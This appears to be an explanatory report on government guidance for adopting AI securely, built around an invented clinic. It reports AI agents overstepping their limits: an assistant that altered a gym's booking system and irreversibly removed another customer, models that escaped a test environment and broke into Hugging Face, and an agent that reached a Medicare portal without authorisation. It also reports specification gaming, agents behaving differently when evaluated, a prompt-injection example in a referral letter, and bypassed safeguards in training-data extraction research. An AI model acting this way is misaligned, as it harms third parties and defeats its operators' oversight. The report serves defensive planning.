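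The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack worked only on that version of ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but another of the paper's results still matters for anyone testing a model. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of passages it had already output, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. An organisation that relied on this obvious test for memorised data would have missed nearly all of those passages.

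Newer models have also reproduced training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the start of a book and asked it to continue. Two did so only after the team bypassed their safeguards. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures are not a ranking, and most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less.

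A famous book is an extreme case, because the training data probably contains many copies of it. Nasr and colleagues found that repeated text was easier to extract, which suggests that a customer's letter is at much less risk if a model was trained on it only once. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on a small set of records may train on each record several times, which makes the records easier to extract. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) examines this kind of leak in chatbots built for particular tasks, and *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) considers companies that use their users' conversations to fine-tune models for health care or legal work.

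Claims of extraction need checking because a model can hallucinate personal data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an older open model, GPT-J-6B, that produced an average of 374 real email addresses from 5,000 almost empty prompts. The researchers counted only addresses they found in the training data, since a model asked for an address will nearly always write something that looks like one. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticised another team's claim that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, because the team counted matches of just five words, which can easily occur by chance. Cooper, who worked on both the ChatGPT and the book experiments, still accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier.

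### Which organisations each threat concerns

An organisation that only uses a supplier's chatbot must deal with hallucination and with the information its staff type into it. Model stealing harms the supplier, and extraction can expose the customer's information only if the supplier has trained the model on it. Defences against copying could still affect customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect malicious distillation. A business that sends thousands of similar automated prompts for an innocent reason might be suspected and receive worse answers without knowing it.

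An organisation that runs an open model unchanged on its own servers can keep its staff's data there, but the model will still hallucinate. A competitor has no reason to steal the model, since anyone can download it, and an attacker who extracted training data from it would get only the original developer's data.

An organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model on its own data takes on the risks of model stealing and extraction of its training data. An insurer that uses such a model on a public quote page has reason to worry about both. A hospital that lets only its clinicians query a fine-tuned model has less reason to worry about competitors copying it, but a clinician might still get the model to reveal details from patient records they have no right to open.

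## The twelve questions and what they can protect

After the five threats, the agencies list twelve questions and give brief advice on each. Six are best settled before an organisation adopts an AI system, three concern access and recovery, and three apply once the system is in use.

In the table, "main" marks a threat that the advice directly reduces, and "some" marks a partial or indirect effect. The agencies state only a few of these links, and the others follow from how the measures work.

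| Question about | Data poisoning | Manipulated inputs | Hallucination | Privacy and intellectual property | Model stealing and data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security framework | some | | | some | some |
| Privacy duties | | | | main | some |
| Secure design and supply chain | main | some | | some | some |
| Trial | | some | some | | |
| Known limits | | | main | | |
| Qualified staff | | | main | main | |
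| Multi-factor authentication | main | | | some | some |
| Privileged access | main | | | some | some |
| Backups | some | | | | |
| Health checks | some | | some | | |
| Logging and monitoring | some | some | | some | some |
| Incident response | some | some | some | some | some |

Manipulated inputs and model stealing have no "main" entry. Most of the advice is about controlling who can get into a system or change it. But an attacker with only an ordinary user's access can send a hostile input or copy a model through its answers.

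In an invented example, a clinic's doctors use a supplier's chatbot to summarise referral letters and draft replies. The clinic also hosts its own triage model, which sorts patients' online requests into urgent and routine. The clinic made this model by downloading an open model and fine-tuning it on past requests that its nurses had sorted.

### Before adoption

The agencies first ask whether the organisation has implemented the cyber security framework for its country, such as the Essential Eight in Australia. The framework matters most for the triage model, which runs on an ordinary server. An intruder with the administrator's password could tamper with the model without knowing anything about AI. For the chatbot, the framework protects the clinic's computers and accounts but not the supplier's.

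To protect patients' privacy, the clinic should find out where the supplier stores the letters, whether the supplier trains models on them, and what happens to them when the contract ends. It needs the answers before a doctor pastes in the first letter, because it cannot undo a disclosure. With the triage model, the requests stay in the building, but the clinic must still check that it is allowed to train a model on messages that patients sent for another reason.

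The agencies' advice on secure design and the supply chain is brief. They recommend choosing open suppliers, assessing the supply chain and knowing where any training data came from. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), published that October, goes much further. It covers data, models, software, hardware and third-party services, and pairs most risks with a "key question" and a set of mitigations.

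Several of these would help the clinic with the model it downloaded. A model file can contain malicious code that runs when someone loads it, and ASD reports that such files still get past the checks on popular sharing sites. The clinic can choose a file format that cannot run code. It can also compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since publication, but a model poisoned before then will also match.

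ASD also recommends asking about AI features that suppliers add to existing products. The clinic might have assessed its appointment software years ago, before the supplier added a feature that sends patients' messages to a language model. The 2024 questions are about adopting an AI system, so a clinic could easily overlook one that arrived in an update.

A trial lets an organisation test a system where mistakes do little harm. The clinic could give the chatbot invented letters and run the triage model for a month while nurses still sorted every request themselves. Trials are less reliable for AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. It recommends giving an agent more access and independence in stages, and withdrawing both if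 the agent fails.

The trial would also help the clinic answer the question about the system's limits. The agencies suggest finding out its rates of false positives and false negatives. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive in the month and 50 are urgent. The model finds 45 of the urgent ones and wrongly marks 95 of the other 950 as urgent, so it is right 90% of the time. A model that marked everything as routine would be right 95% of the time but miss all 50 urgent ones, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model works for the clinic. The five urgent patients the model missed matter more. The agencies do not say how many missed patients would be too many, which depends on how soon a nurse reads the routine requests.

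The last question in this group is whether the organisation has qualified staff. The agencies want users to know what they may enter into a system and how far to rely on its answers. A clinic can teach that in an afternoon, but it may have nobody who can maintain a model. If it hires a contractor, another outsider gains access to the server and the patients' requests. The clinic might do better to start with the later guidance for small businesses from ASD's ACSC, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and an Australian small business council. CADE's *Australia and New Zealand issue guidance on artificial intelligence and cyber security* describes that guidance.

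### Access and recovery

Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity besides a password. The agencies recommend a kind that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, for AI systems and wherever an organisation keeps training data. This would stop someone with a nurse's stolen password from relabelling the triage model's training examples, though the nurse could still do so.

The question about privileged access also deals with insiders. The agencies advise giving each person only the access their task needs, known as least privilege, and regularly reviewing privileged accounts. In the clinic, nurses could submit corrections to the training data without being able to replace the model, and the contractor's account could expire when the job ends.

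Both questions are written for human users. An agent needs access to systems too, usually through a secret key that an attacker can steal and reuse. The 2026 guidance therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, using credentials that expire when a job is complete, and checking permissions again at each request. In one of its scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

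The clinic would face a similar risk if its chatbot became an agent that could send email and edit patient records. To summarise a letter, the agent only needs to read that letter, though giving it a doctor's full access would be convenient. If it could do nothing but read the letter, an instruction hidden there could do little more than distort the summary.

The agencies recommend backups of the model and its training data, but an organisation may no longer have a copy from before the poisoning. Suppose the clinic retrains its triage model every month and keeps the last three versions. If someone poisons the data in March and a nurse notices the fault in August, all three versions will contain it. The clinic would be safer if it also kept the original download and stored each month's training data separately, labelled by date. It could then retrain without the suspect months, if it could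 identify them.

### In operation

Health checks periodically test whether a system still works as intended. The agencies' main concern here is data drift, a growing difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a new illness might lead patients to describe symptoms that were not in the triage model's training data. The agencies suggest regularly updating the training data with information from the system's normal use to help prevent drift.

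This advice can conflict with the guide's warning about data poisoning. If the clinic retrained on incoming requests without checking them, patients could poison its model as Twitter users poisoned Tay, though the patients wouldn't need to be malicious. Patients might discover that mentioning chest pain gets them an earlier appointment, and some would mention it when they had none. If the clinic also used the model's own decisions as labels, it would be training the model on its mistakes as if they were correct.

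The clinic can reduce this risk by training only on labels that a nurse has confirmed and by testing every new version on a fixed set of old requests kept out of training. ASD's 2025 supply-chain guidance adds another technique, training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them. If the model trained on April's requests behaves differently from the others, someone should check that month's data.

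The agencies give more detailed advice on logging and monitoring. They say an organisation should record the system's inputs and outputs, watch for changes in its behaviour and monitor logins to the places that hold models, training data and backups. They also recommend looking out for rapid, repetitive prompts, which can indicate an automated attempt at prompt injection.

That could expose someone who tries hundreds of jailbreaks on a chatbot or sends thousands of queries to copy a model. It would miss a referral letter containing a hidden one-line instruction for the chatbot to leave out the patient's allergies, because the doctor uploads the letter once and asks for a summary as usual. If the log includes the letter's text, it may help the clinic work out afterwards what happened, but by then a doctor may have relied on the summary. Taking allergies from the patient's record instead of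 the chatbot is better protection.

The 2026 guidance recommends monitoring agents' internal steps and tool use as well as their inputs and outputs. It acknowledges that this is difficult, because the logs are long and repetitive and agents can work faster than people can watch them. It also advises keeping agents from writing to their own logs. In another of its scenarios, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Logs also create a privacy risk, because a complete record of the clinic's prompts would be a second collection of patient information to protect.

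The final question is what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The agencies recommend an incident response plan that covers AI, with defined roles and a way to keep the business running, and a contract that divides responsibility between customer and supplier. The clinic's plan could be for nurses to sort the requests by hand if it stops trusting the triage model. That plan may no longer work if the clinic has come to depend on the model and employs fewer nurses, so the clinic should occasionally practise a day without it.

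The clinic has far more control over the model it hosts than over the chatbot:

| Question about | Supplier's chatbot | Clinic's own triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Security framework | Itself: its own devices. By contract: the supplier's security | Itself |
| Privacy duties | By contract: storage, training and deletion | Itself |
| Secure design and supply chain | By contract: what the supplier will disclose. Cannot: inspect the training data | Itself: check the download and its own data. Cannot: rule out earlier poisoning |
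| Trial | Itself, with invented letters | Itself, alongside nurses |
| Known limits | Itself: check sample summaries. By contract: notice of model changes | Itself: measure missed urgent cases |
| Qualified staff | Itself: train doctors | Itself, or through a contractor |
| Multi-factor authentication | Itself, if the product offers it | Itself |
| Privileged access | Itself: staff accounts. By contract: the supplier's administrators | Itself |
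| Backups | Itself: letters and summaries. Cannot: copy the model | Itself |
| Health checks | Itself: repeat a fixed set of tests. Cannot: retrain the model | Itself |
| Logging and monitoring | Itself: activity on its devices. By contract: the supplier's logs | Itself |
| Incident response | Itself: stop using it. By contract: notice of breaches. Cannot: repair the model | Itself |

"Itself" means only that nobody else can prevent the action. A clinic without the money or skill to test and monitor its own triage model might be safer with a supplier's product, even though it would have less control over it. "By contract" depends on bargaining power, and a small clinic will usually have to accept a large supplier's standard terms or go elsewhere.

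### When a system acts against its user's intention

None of the guide's five threats covers an AI system that takes a harmful action of its own while carrying out an ordinary request. ASD and its co-authors addressed this in the 2026 guidance under goal misalignment. Their example is an agent tasked with keeping a computer system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates because installing them requires a restart. The agent meets its target in a way its owner would not have approved, which researchers call specification gaming.

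In a notice of 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had booked classes at an Australian gym. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. ASD described the incident as an example of the risks in its May guidance.

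ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to limit their access and to have a person review and approve what they do. Restricting agents to such tasks would probably not have prevented the incident, since booking a gym class is low-risk and the harm came from the method the agent used. Human approval would have helped more, but only if the agent had needed it before changing another customer's place and not just before starting.

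The May guidance has a better test for organisations. It recommends classifying each action by its possible impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it, and requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Someone who must approve hundreds of harmless steps a day may stop reading them, which is another reason to reserve approval for actions that affect other people or are hard to undo.

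The agent was the customer's, not the gym's, so the gym could have answered all twelve questions without preparing for this. The invented clinic has the same problem if patients' AI assistants use its online booking page. Its server needs to reject forbidden bookings, because an agent may find a way round a page that only hides the option. ASD's notice advises businesses with online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and require suitable authentication.

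More capable agents have caused more serious incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI models had left their test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in other software. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the solution to the test. OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards that normally apply, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave like this. But it shows that an agent can break through a barrier its operator expected to contain it. ASD responded by recommending several overlapping controls, including isolation, live monitoring and a way to halt the agent.

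In September, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, an alert with advice on reducing those risks. The same month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare statistics in June. The agent reached public and non-public files but no personal information, according to *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site* (Jones, 2026). OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had not known about the incident for months. The guide's advice on logging therefore applies to agents as well, but logs of their actions are of little use if nobody examines them in time.

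### How an organisation can tell whether it has done enough

The agencies do not rank the twelve questions, set minimum standards for the answers or provide a test of compliance. A clinic with little money cannot tell from the list whether to buy security keys or pay someone to check its training data. Two organisations could both report that they carry out health checks, even if one does so weekly and the other every two years.

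This is partly deliberate. The guide's stated aim, repeated in the Australian Digital Health Agency's catalogue, is to summarise some important threats and prompt organisations to consider what they can do. A fixed ranking would not suit both systems in the invented clinic anyway. For the chatbot, the contract and the rules for staff should come first, because the clinic cannot undo a leak. For the triage model, the clinic should first find out how many urgent patients the model misses.

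The agencies also leave much of the detail to fuller frameworks, such as the Essential Eight, which has maturity levels, and the ISM, which has auditable controls. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* describes how the June 2026 edition of the ISM treats AI as something to protect, as a participant in software development and as a tool for defence. An organisation that answers the question about frameworks properly will therefore get much of the precision that the other eleven questions lack, at least for ordinary security, although a clinic could not use a general framework to work out how many mistakes its triage model may safely make.

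There appear to be no independent assessments of the guide and no published figures on how many organisations follow it. The academics who praised it in January 2024 were responding to its publication, before there were any results to judge. ASD's 2025 supply-chain guidance cites surveys in which around 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak and 13% had reported breaches of their AI systems, and research in which around 25% had suffered data poisoning. It does not name these studies in the text, and the figures do not show whether the affected organisations had taken the recommended measures. The closest evidence on compliance is the national auditor's criticism of federal agencies for not fully applying the Essential Eight, which are compulsory for them. Organisations may well have done less to follow the twelve questions, which are voluntary.
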